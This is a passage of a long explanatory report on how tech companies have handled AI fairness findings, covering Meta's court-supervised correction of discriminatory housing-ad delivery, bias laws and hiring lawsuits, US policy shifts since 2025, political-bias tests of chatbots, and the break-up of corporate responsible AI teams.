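The effect of executive support is harder to assess. Prabhakar Raghavan, who had overseen Gmail's engineering, defended the pronoun block. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) reports that Margaret Stewart, a vice president, founded Facebook's Responsible Innovation team in 2018. Google Cloud's committee included managers. Support from senior staff probably made all these changes easier, but senior staff also take part when a company rejects a finding, so their involvement alone doesn't predict the outcome. Having someone with the authority and willingness to refuse a launch or a deal seems to matter more.

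Companies and their staff chose to publicise several of these cases, so the list probably leaves out less flattering ones. It may also leave out successes that nobody reported, such as a company quietly dropping a feature during development.

Precautions from 2026 are difficult to connect to a particular finding. Copilot Cowork refuses to profile people, and Google (2026) says it releases models and products in stages across languages and regions to allow time for safety checks. Both look more like general precautions than responses to a bias that employees had discovered.

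### Removing a feature without repairing the model

Most of these companies removed a feature instead of making it work equally well for everyone. Removing a feature is usually quicker, but it can leave the original fault in place, as Google's removal of the "gorilla" label did. Blocking gendered pronouns in Gmail's suggestions would not have changed what the model had learned about investors. Kulynych tested Twitter's cropping model after the company had stopped using it on most photos, and found that it still favoured slim young faces.

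The bias could still return in another product. Google also applied its pronoun ban to Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to messages, but engineers would need to remember the ban whenever they used a similar model elsewhere. People who found the feature useful also lose it.

But some features aren't worth repairing. Johnson and colleagues note that companies and governments usually respond to harm by trying to fix the algorithm, and so assume it should exist. More varied training photos would not enable Microsoft's software to identify what a person feels if experts can't agree on what an emotion is. A perfectly balanced cropping model would still rank the people in a photo by importance, a choice Twitter's users could easily make themselves.

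Credit scoring is different because lenders need some way to decide who gets credit. When Google refused to build the model, the financial company presumably kept using its old methods or found another supplier, and either could discriminate just as much. The refusal kept Google from contributing to the harm, but it may not have helped borrowers at all.

A company can sometimes repair a product without a new model, as LinkedIn did with its re-ranking. A better test of a repair is whether people get fairer results wherever the company uses the model. Gmail's block meets this test for pronouns in the two features it covers, although users may still see other stereotypes.

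Fixes that change the model itself tend to take longer. In March 2020 an academic study found that speech-recognition products from across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft admitted that its testing before release had not covered enough varieties of speech. It hired a sociolinguist, an expert on how speech differs between communities, and began collecting more recordings, which meant working out how to do so respectfully with the people its product had served poorly. When Microsoft described this work more than two years after the study, it gave no figure for how far the gap had closed.

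## Do laws, lawsuits and political pressure strengthen the teams?

Legal pressure has most helped fairness work when it required a company to reach a measured result and let outsiders check it, as with Facebook's housing advertisements. Most other laws on algorithmic bias require less, and lawmakers have postponed or narrowed some of the most ambitious ones. Since 2025 the US government has also pressed companies to test for political lean, while doing less about differences by race or sex.

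### The case over Facebook's housing advertisements

The US housing department charged Facebook with discrimination in March 2019. Days earlier, Facebook had settled lawsuits by civil rights groups and agreed to stop advertisers from choosing audiences for housing, job and credit advertisements by age, sex or postal code. The settlement did not resolve the part of the charge about Facebook's own software. When an advertiser asks to reach everyone in a city, Facebook still has to choose which of them see the advertisement, and it favours those its models predict will respond.

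The Justice Department took over the case and sued in June 2022. It alleged that Facebook had let advertisers target or exclude people by protected attributes. It also alleged that Facebook relied on protected attributes in its ad delivery models and in a tool that found users who "look like" an advertiser's existing audience (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Justice Department Finalizes Compliance Metrics for Meta's (Formerly Facebook) Target Advertising System*, 2023). The groups allegedly shut out included African Americans, Muslims and people interested in wheelchair ramps, according to National Mortgage Professional's *D.O.J. Settlement*.

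Facebook, by then called Meta, settled immediately, and the court approved the agreement six days after the Justice Department filed its complaint. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum available, according to the department's summary of the case. Its revenue that year was about $117 billion, or roughly the amount of the penalty every 30 seconds. The changes to its products mattered far more than the penalty. Meta dropped the look-alike tool for housing ads, agreed not to offer housing advertisers targeting options related to protected attributes, and had to build a system to correct its ad delivery.

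In 2019, Instagram's managers reportedly told researchers to stop studying racial bias. Meta's later settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing advertisements required it to estimate race on a large scale and meet numerical targets, so nobody inside the company had to persuade a product manager that the gap was worth closing. Meta also said it would use the same approach for job and credit advertisements, which the lawsuit didn't cover, according to RTTNews' *Meta, US Dept. of Justice Reach Settlement Over Discriminating Housing Ads*.

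### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta called its correction the Variance Reduction System, where "variance" means the difference between the people who could have seen an advertisement and the people who did.

1. **Sample the eligible audience.** Meta draws a random sample of the users who match the advertiser's choices. It expects a sample of at least 4,500 people.

2. **Count the actual audience.** Once enough people have seen the advertisement, Meta totals the views by sex and by estimated race. It estimates race from surnames and postal areas, using BISG, and adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them.

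3. **Calculate the variance.** Meta uses a measure called earth mover's distance. In this case, it is the smallest share of one audience that would have to change groups to match the other. If women make up 50 percent of the eligible audience but 60 percent of the views, the variance is 10 percent.

4. **Adjust delivery.** Advertisements compete in an automatic auction for each space on a user's screen. The winner depends partly on the advertiser's bid and partly on how likely the user is to respond. The system raises or lowers the housing advertisement's value in these auctions, and uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find the adjustments that bring the two audiences closer together.

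5. **Measure again.** The system repeats the comparison for as long as the advertisement runs.

Meta reported its results every four months. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted, then recalculated the variance of each housing advertisement and the share of advertisements within each limit. The figures for May to August 2024 come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

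| Limit on variance | At least 300 views: required | Achieved | More than 1,000 views: required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, but about one in seven of the more widely seen advertisements still had a racial variance above 10 percent, and nearly a third had a variance above 5 percent.

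Guidehouse's results matched Meta's exactly, but the check was only partial. Guidehouse had no individual records from the period, so it worked from totals that Meta supplied and tested Meta's method on artificial data. It found that the results were sensitive to how sure Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group, but accepted Meta's 50 percent threshold as consistent with common practice.

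The targets also have weaknesses that checking the arithmetic would not reveal. Suppose 600 men and 400 women see an advertisement for which equal numbers of each are eligible. Meta could close the gap by showing it to 200 fewer men, without showing it to any more women. It could also show the advertisement again to women who had already seen it, because the targets are based on views, not people. And since each advertisement counts equally, Meta could meet the targets by correcting small campaigns without correcting the largest. The settlement permitted all this, but that doesn't prove Meta did any of it. Outside researchers who tested the system with real advertisements found that it reduced variance but raised advertisers' costs.

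When the Justice Department agreed the targets, it announced that the court's oversight would last until June 27, 2026. The department's list of Guidehouse's reports ends in December 2024, and the department last updated *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* (2025) on January 24, 2025, four days after Donald Trump returned to office. That record doesn't show whether Meta met its targets after August 2024, whether the court extended its oversight, or whether Meta kept the system afterwards. If oversight ended on schedule, employees who want to keep the system now have to defend it without a court order.

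### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the most demanding rules on bias, but the main ones do not apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants, targets job advertisements or scores people for credit. Developers will have to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The Act also lets them use sensitive data such as race for this purpose, under strict safeguards, if other data is not enough. That would remove a common reason for not measuring racial bias.

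These duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and the start date for uses such as hiring and credit is now December 2027. Some bans already apply, including one since February 2025 that stops employers and schools from using AI to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A photo service that works less well for darker-skinned customers would usually fall outside the high-risk rules.

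Colorado passed the first broad American law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but it never took effect. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law in April 2026 and that the state repealed and replaced it on May 14. The new law drops the general duty of care and concentrates on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones and offering human review. A company can explain each rejection without ever comparing rejection rates between groups, so from a fairness team's point of view, PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is generous in describing the change as a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes.

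Colorado's replacement law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as California's privacy rules on automated decisions. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes Colorado's law as narrower than its predecessor and notes that many systems may fall outside California's rules. It is uncertain how strictly Colorado will enforce its law. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's suit. The state's attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that this promise isn't binding and asked for at least 12 months' grace after the final rules appear (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Businesses have a reasonable complaint about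 timing, since the final rules will appear only shortly before the law takes effect.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use software to screen candidates to have an independent auditor test it every year and to publish the selection rates by sex and race. No result counts as a failure, so an employer could publish a selection rate for Black applicants that is half the rate for white applicants and keep using the software, although it might then face a lawsuit under other laws.

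Enforcement has been weak. Researchers who checked 391 employers in the rule's first months found only 18 published audits. Some of the others may have had no duty to publish, because the rule covers only software that largely replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. But in December 2025, the state comptroller reported that state auditors had found at least 17 apparent violations among 32 companies where the city had found one.

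### Lawsuits over automated hiring and dismissal

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact is using a practice that disadvantages a group without a good enough business reason, even if nobody intended the harm. Most algorithmic bias would fall under disparate impact, because engineers rarely program a system to reject a group.

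iTutorGroup, which hired online tutors, used software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant discovered this by applying again with a later date of birth. The company paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal lawsuit. The age limits were written into the program, so a fairness team would have had little to measure.

Derek Mobley's case against Workday is closer to the problems fairness teams study. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, says employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 a federal judge allowed him to sue Workday itself, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 she let other applicants over 40 join his age discrimination claim. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says its customers make the hiring decisions. Neither ruling decided whether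 the software is biased. The first matters to fairness teams because it puts legal risk on the company that builds a product as well as on its customers.

In January 2026, two applicants sued Eightfold, another maker of hiring software, on different grounds. They argue that its scores are consumer reports, like credit reports, which people have a right to see and correct. If they are right, applicants could challenge a score without first proving that it was biased.

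The best-known dismissal case involving bias comes from Britain. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, lost his work with Uber Eats in 2021 after its face-recognition check repeatedly failed to match his photographs. Uber said that humans also reviewed such cases. It paid him a settlement in 2024, so no tribunal ruled on whether the software was worse at recognising Black people. In 2023, a Dutch court ruled that Uber had dismissed some drivers with too little human involvement. The drivers' claim relied on data-protection law, and they did not have to show that the software treated any group worse.

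### The change in US policy since 2025

President Biden's 2023 order on AI called on the government to reduce algorithmic discrimination, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In April 2025 he told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as the law allowed. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles discrimination at work, took down its guidance on AI in hiring and told staff to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact. Individuals can still bring such claims under employment law, because only Congress can change the statute.

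Technical guidance changed too. In March 2025 WIRED reported that the government's standards institute, NIST, had removed "AI fairness" and "responsible AI" from the skills it expected of its outside research partners and asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias". That July the White House published an AI Action Plan. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* says the plan aimed to remove "bureaucratic red tape". The plan also recommended deleting references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's guide to AI risk, which many companies follow voluntarily.

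On the same day, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model must be truthful and accurate when users ask for facts, and its developer must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless a user asks for them or can easily see them. Guidance in December 2025 told agencies to put these principles into contracts and to collect documents from suppliers, such as usage policies and summaries of how they built and tested a model. A supplier that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its product.

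Defenders of the order can point to the failure it cites, in which image software changed the race or sex of historical figures, as Google's Gemini did in 2024. A government is entitled to decide what it buys, and the order does not regulate what companies sell to anyone else. It also lets suppliers comply largely by disclosing their models' instructions and test results, which fairness researchers have long asked for. Supporters of the change on disparate impact add that fear of unequal results can lead employers to choose people by race.

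Critics answer that the order itself is not neutral. Its examples of ideology all come from the left, including "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias", which are also subjects of academic research. A company that wants federal contracts might therefore avoid any correction that an official could call ideological. For example, if a chatbot describes nearly every engineer as a man and its developer trains it to vary its answers, the order doesn't make clear whether the developer has corrected an error or added an ideology.

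The dispute extends to state laws. In 2026, a White House framework proposed that federal law override state laws on AI, but Congress has not enacted it (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* argues that the framework would treat compulsory bias audits as an "ideological agenda". Its example is microloans, which women repay more reliably than men, though they receive fewer and smaller ones. If the lender's model causes that gap, closing it would make the predictions more accurate, which is hard to describe as ideological. This example falls outside the procurement order, however, which covers language models that the government buys, not lenders' credit models.

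### How companies test chatbots for political lean

Political pressure can bring fairness researchers money and staff, as it did for Facebook's team in 2018. More recent pressure has encouraged companies to publish tests for a kind of bias that most earlier fairness work left out.

OpenAI published its method in October 2025 in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. Its researchers wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. For each topic, they worded the question in five ways, from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. Another model then checked ChatGPT's answers for five faults:

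- giving a political opinion as its own
- presenting only one side when several are reasonable
- dismissing the user's view
- encouraging the user's anger
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than their predecessors. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on emotional ones, and strongly liberal questions led to more bias than strongly conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. That figure covers answers on all topics, including recipes and homework. If 1 percent of the answers were about politics, the rate among those could be as high as 1 percent.

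Anthropic tested its Claude models and competitors' models for political bias by comparing their answers to paired requests, such as one to argue for a Democratic policy and another to argue for the Republican alternative. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. One of Anthropic's models judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and detailed, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the chatbot refused either request. It rated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 percent.

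Anthropic graded its competitors with its own model, which is an obvious conflict of interest. It repeated the grading with GPT-5 and got broadly similar results, and it released the test for others to run. The test covered American politics in single exchanges, so it could miss a lean that builds up over a long conversation. All the models named here are now more than a year old, and their makers have released newer ones.

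A deeper problem with comparing pairs is that when the evidence strongly favours one side of a factual dispute, two equally enthusiastic essays will be even-handed, but one will be misleading. Facebook's staff disagreed about the same problem when dealing with misinformation. These tests are a useful addition to fairness work, but they don't measure whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in non-standard English. Political opinion also isn't a protected attribute in most of American law.

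### Does the White House Accord cover discrimination?

In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). It calls for four layers of checks on the most advanced models. Companies should monitor their models, have an internal team confirm that the controls work, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of directors oversee all of this (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

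This resembles what many fairness researchers have wanted for years, but the accord does not name discrimination as a risk. The text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and models that hack into other systems. The list begins with "areas like", so a company could include bias, but those commitments don't require it to. The accord also covers only frontier models, which leaves out most of the older software that ranks job applicants or delivers advertisements. Microsoft, which has one of the most developed responsible AI programmes, has not signed the accord.

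The accord is not law either. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation. Reuters reported in early December that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could still require the new teams to look for discrimination, but the teams have no duty to do so yet.

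### Does legal risk discourage companies from measuring bias?

Andrus and colleagues heard about company lawyers who feared that plaintiffs would use the results of a fairness test in court. The lawyers have grounds for this fear, because in the United States someone who sues a company can usually demand its relevant internal documents. In a disparate-impact case over hiring, the applicant has to show that a practice disadvantages a group. The employer can reply that the practice is necessary for its business, but the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked as well. A fairness team's finding typically contains both the measured gap and a recommended alternative, which is much of what the applicant needs.

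Acting on a finding can be legally risky too. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The city feared a lawsuit from the Black candidates, but the court held that the city needed strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit to justify discarding the results. Federal law also bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests for different races or sexes. Engineers who find a gap between groups in hiring software therefore can't lower the cutoff for one of them. They have to look for a better prediction target or better data, which takes longer.

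An employer can be liable for disparate impact even if it didn't know about the gap between groups, and an applicant's expert can measure that gap during a lawsuit from the employer's own records. Early testing gives a company the chance to fix a problem before it affects more people. Fear of testing makes more sense for a company that expects to find a gap and leave it unfixed.

Some companies have lawyers commission the tests, so that legal privilege may keep the results confidential. This allows the work to go ahead, but it can prevent researchers from publishing a finding or warning colleagues who are building a similar product. It is hard to measure how much legal risk discourages testing, because a test that lawyers stopped leaves no result. The main evidence comes from interviews. LinkedIn's publication of its methods for measuring racial bias shows that the risk doesn't deter every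 company.

Lawmakers can change these incentives. American lending and housing laws let a lender keep some voluntary tests out of court if it corrects the problems it finds. The protection covers tests that create new information, such as sending pairs of people to pose as borrowers, but not statistical analysis of existing loans, which is closer to what fairness teams do. Under California employment rules that took effect in October 2025, courts can consider whether an employer tested its software for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. An employer there takes a legal risk if it doesn't test, and a larger one if it tests and then sets the findings aside.

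## What has become of the teams since 2022?

Between September 2022 and January 2024, Meta, Twitter, Microsoft, Twitch and Google closed or broke up teams that worked on fairness. Most of these companies said the work would continue elsewhere, usually closer to the products. Google has since moved its remaining responsible AI staff twice.

### Closures and break-ups, 2022 to 2024

| Date | Team | Size | What happened | Explanation |
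|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Meta, Responsible Innovation | About two dozen | Closed | Teams working on specific issues would take over |
| November 2022 | Twitter, META | Not announced | All but one member laid off | Company-wide losses |
| March 2023 | Microsoft, Ethics and Society | 7, down from about 30 | Closed | Investment in responsible AI was growing elsewhere |
| March 2023 | Twitch, ethical AI | Not announced | Closed | Product teams would be responsible for bias |
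| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Not announced | Members moved to other groups | Staff would be closer to core products |
| January 2024 | Google, Responsible Innovation | About 30 | Split in two | The work would become stronger |

Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, which had advised Facebook Dating to leave out a race filter. When The Wall Street Journal reported the closure, a Meta spokesman said that most members would do similar work elsewhere in the company, but Meta did not guarantee them new jobs.

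Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022 and laid off about half its employees a week later. Those laid off included Rumman Chowdhury and nearly all of her META team, which had measured the bias in Twitter's photo crops. Musk said that Twitter had no choice about the layoffs because it was losing more than $4 million a day, but that doesn't explain why it closed META in particular.

Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service, closed its team while cutting more than 400 jobs. Twitch declined to comment, so the explanation in the table comes from a person who described the decision to the Financial Times.

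Meta's Responsible AI team succeeded SAIL, the team Joaquin Quiñonero Candela started in 2018. Layoffs had already shrunk the Responsible AI team by November 2023, when Meta moved most of its remaining members to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

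Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote rules, while the Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply them to particular products. The team's tools included Judgment Call, a card game in which product staff wrote imaginary reviews of their product from the point of view of people it might affect.

According to the newsletter Platformer, Microsoft's team was at its largest in 2020, with about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. That October, Microsoft cut it to seven people in a reorganisation, moving most of the others elsewhere in the company. Microsoft had just licensed OpenAI's GPT-3. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, told the team that pressure from the chief executive and the chief technology officer to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very, very high".

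An employee asked Montgomery to reconsider because of the harm Microsoft's products could do to society. He refused, saying the pressures would remain the same. He said the team was "evolving" and that more of its work would take place inside the product teams. The people who stayed said they were then too few to carry out their plans.

In 2022 the team examined Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E model to make pictures from written descriptions. When testers typed only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, the results were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team warned in a memo that this could hurt artists' livelihoods and damage Microsoft's reputation. It suggested blocking the names of living artists, or setting up a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for the name.

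Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before releasing the tool in its test countries. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes, but it did not describe its changes in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether they were adequate.

The warning was about artists' work, not bias against a group, so it is not evidence that Microsoft set aside a fairness finding, though people often cite the team's closure as a defeat for fairness work. The warning does suggest that the team had little power over a product that executives were rushing to release.

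Microsoft closed the team on March 6, 2023, as part of 10,000 layoffs. It had added an OpenAI chatbot to Bing a month earlier. Current and former employees said the closure left nobody dedicated to connecting the company's AI principles with product design, according to the Social Science Research Council's extract from Platformer's report, *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Microsoft replied that it still had its Office of Responsible AI and was increasing its overall investment in responsible AI work.

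Microsoft's figures support that reply. Natasha Crampton, who led the Office, wrote in May 2023 that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI at Microsoft, and by the end of the year there were more than 400. The loss of seven people was small by comparison. But only 129 of the 350 worked on it full time, and the total included people working on security, privacy and safety as well as fairness. And a larger staff of rule-writers would not necessarily replace people who worked out with designers what a rule meant for their product.

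### Google's teams move into DeepMind and out again

In April 2023 Google merged its Google Brain laboratory with DeepMind to build more capable models. Responsible AI stayed in Google Research, under James Manyika (Li, 2023). The researchers best placed to study bias in Google's models were therefore in a different organisation from the people building Gemini.

The following January, Google split up its Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed products against the company's principles. WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported that the team had lost its leader, Jen Gennai, who had disputed her reviewers' account of the Bard assessment. A spokesman said that about 90 percent of the staff had moved to Trust and Safety, which deals with abuse of Google's services, and that the rest would stay in place. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, but some employees did not know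 how Google would handle future reviews, and the spokesman would not explain.

Gemini's historically false pictures of people appeared within weeks of the reorganisation. No published evidence shows that the reorganisation caused the failure, and staff had presumably built the feature before it happened.

In April 2024 Google also moved the responsible AI teams in Google Research into DeepMind. Pichai, in *Building for our AI future*, told employees that this would put them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". He said the move would clarify who was accountable, and that Google was standardising its launch requirements for AI features. The rest of his memo was largely about working faster, but he also told employees not to use the company as "a personal platform" or to "debate politics". Google had just dismissed employees who protested against its cloud contract with the Israeli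 government, so the warning wasn't aimed at fairness researchers in particular, but people who study race or political bias could reasonably have worried about whether it covered their work.

In August 2026, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis handed day-to-day control of the laboratory to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became its chair. Jeff Dean, who had defended Google's rejection of "Stochastic Parrots", left to start a research company. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told employees about these changes in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Pichai wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work", and neither man mentioned the responsibility team. Five days later, Nolan (2026) gave a much more negative account of the laboratory in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.

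In early September, Google moved DeepMind's responsibility team of about 90 people to global affairs, its lobbying and policy division, although staff feared that this would weaken their independence and their contact with Gemini's developers. DIGITIMES reports that they also feared missing cybersecurity threats in new models. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, Google denied that the move would weaken its safety work and said it would bring related teams closer together.

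Google's history gives its answer some support. Responsible Innovation and Trust and Safety were both already part of global affairs in January 2024, so the move probably did bring related teams together. The two reviewers who objected to Bard's release in 2023 had also worked in that division. This shows that its staff could write an unwelcome assessment, though what happened to their recommendation is less reassuring.

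The best argument against moving responsible AI staff out of the laboratory is the one Pichai made in 2024, that they work better when they are close to the people building models. If that is right, the move should make them less effective. Google may have concluded that coordination between responsibility teams now matters more, but its published statement did not explain the change.

### How much of the 90-person team's work was on fairness?

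Fairness was probably a small part of the team's work by 2026, though Google has published no breakdown. Press accounts mention tasks such as testing models for weapons risks and studying the psychological effects of chatbots, but none that involve looking for bias.

DeepMind was working on bias by 2024. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024) describes tests for biased representation alongside tests for newer dangers, and argues that researchers studying the two kinds of risk should not work "in silos". The paper came out in the same month that Google's responsible AI researchers joined DeepMind. It is unclear how many of them were among the 90 people who left two years later.

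A Google DeepMind job advertisement for an *AI Ethics and Safety Policy Researcher* in its Responsible Development and Innovation team lists persuasion, social intelligence, personalisation, AI agents and robotics as risks to study. Fairness isn't on the list, but the advertisement says the list is incomplete, and it may not be for the team that moved. A researcher hired to study personalisation might still find bias, because a chatbot that adapts to each user could treat groups differently.

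### Did the work move into product teams?

Meta, Microsoft and Google have not published who in their product teams is responsible for testing for bias, how much time those people have for it, or whether they can delay a release. Without this information, outsiders cannot confirm that fairness work has moved into those teams, and must rely on indirect evidence.

An important piece of fairness work at Meta continued after the company broke up its Responsible AI team. Between May and August 2024, Meta met every target for reducing bias in its housing advertisements, as its settlement with the Justice Department required. This is good evidence that a company can reduce bias without a central fairness team, but it is weak evidence about what happened to work that Meta could stop whenever it liked.

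Meta has also given product teams more control over other risks. In May 2025 NPR reported that the company planned to automate up to 90 percent of its reviews of privacy and social risks. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex problems. The plan wasn't specifically about fairness, but it shows that giving responsibility to a product team can also remove review by people outside the team.

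Microsoft made its promise in 2020, when it moved most of Ethics and Society's members to other parts of the company. Product teams gained people with experience of ethics work, but the central team became small enough for Microsoft to close three years later with little disruption. Since then Microsoft has added compulsory requirements and more reviews, which give product teams more to do. The requirements cover many risks, and it is hard to tell how much of the effort goes into comparing results between groups.

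In its 2026 report, Google describes responsible AI as "fully embedded" in product development and research. It cites launch reviews, safety filters and more than 350 exercises in which a specialist team attacked its models. But the words "fairness" and "bias" do not appear in the report, so it doesn't show that bias testing was embedded too.

### What 161 studies found

The broadest evidence about ordinary product teams comes from a review by Deng and colleagues, published in August 2026. They began with 45 studies they already knew, searched four computer science databases and several in other fields, and then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They kept only peer-reviewed studies, published by August 2025, with evidence from people working on AI in industry. Two researchers took notes on the studies, and the whole group sorted the findings into themes.

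The review supports the claim that fairness testing has become more formal. In early studies, many practitioners had never tested a model for bias. Those who had were often reacting to a public scandal or acting on their own initiative, and some found problems by chance or started testing after talking to a colleague. In studies published after 2023, many more described established procedures. Smith and colleagues found fairness specialists with dedicated testing pipelines, and Voria and colleagues found that some developers now tested out of habit. Companies had also created specialist jobs, and some teams were looking for bias in training data before building a model.

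Formal procedures don't always lead to careful testing, however. Studies of finance, recruitment and health care found that companies listed fairness testing as a requirement but rarely gave anyone the expertise or support to do it, even though these industries have anti-discrimination laws and might be expected to test most rigorously.

The trend is also less certain than it looks. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies. Only three observed people at work, and two ran controlled experiments. Interviewees may describe their company's official procedure rather than what happens when a launch is late. Most studies also interviewed different people in different years, so the later interviewees could have worked at more careful companies. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people in the field had come to take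 AI ethics more seriously, but attitudes can improve without any increase in testing.

People who lost their jobs when a team closed may be missing from the later studies too. Suppose that of ten companies with fairness teams, five close them and five write formal procedures. A researcher who then interviews people with fairness jobs will mostly meet staff from the companies that kept their teams, and will correctly report that testing has become more formal where it still exists.

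Five of the nine authors worked at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written studies that qualified for the review. They therefore knew the field well, but also had a stake in the review's conclusions about their employer and their own work. They still reported bad news, and much of the review is about obstacles that remain. The review is also limited by its sample, since most of the studies come from the United States and Europe. It gives the American share inconsistently, as about 80 percent of studies in one place and 38 percent in another.

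The review is compatible with the closures, since companies could have closed central teams while more of their engineers learned to run a fairness toolkit. But the review doesn't follow particular companies before and after a closure, so it doesn't show whether Meta, Microsoft or Google replaced what they cut.

### Have staff and money moved from fairness to catastrophic risk?

Companies now write much more about catastrophic risk and less about fairness. In 2021, for example, Google traced its responsible AI work back to user research on algorithmic fairness in 2014 and a company-wide fairness initiative in 2016. In a timeline in its 2024 update, Google listed fairness and bias among the early research topics and dangerous capabilities among the latest. When it rewrote its AI Principles in February 2025, avoiding unfair bias went from being one of seven objectives to being part of a sentence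 about testing and safeguards.

New teams fit the same pattern. Google formed a Novel AI Testing team to evaluate advanced systems such as agents, according to its 2026 report. The report also describes a council of senior managers and board members that considers the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). Surveys of practitioners offer weaker support. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners ranked fairness relatively high among their priorities in surveys from 2022 and 2023, but below reliability and safety in surveys from 2024 and 2025. There were only four surveys, and the results probably differ because each survey sampled different people.

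None of this shows where the money went. Google (2025) counted more than 300 research papers on "AI responsibility and safety" and $120 million for AI education and training, but did not separate out fairness. Its earlier figures do not isolate dedicated fairness staff either. The responsible AI organisation that was growing to 200 people in 2021 covered several subjects, and the product-fairness programme, which began that year with just over 70 trained advisers, relied on people with other jobs.

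A smaller share for fairness also doesn't have to mean fewer people working on it. If a company had 200 responsible AI staff, half of them working on fairness, and later had 600, a fifth of them working on fairness, the number working on fairness would have risen from 100 to 120. Reports that emphasise new dangers would look much the same if the company had instead dismissed its fairness researchers.

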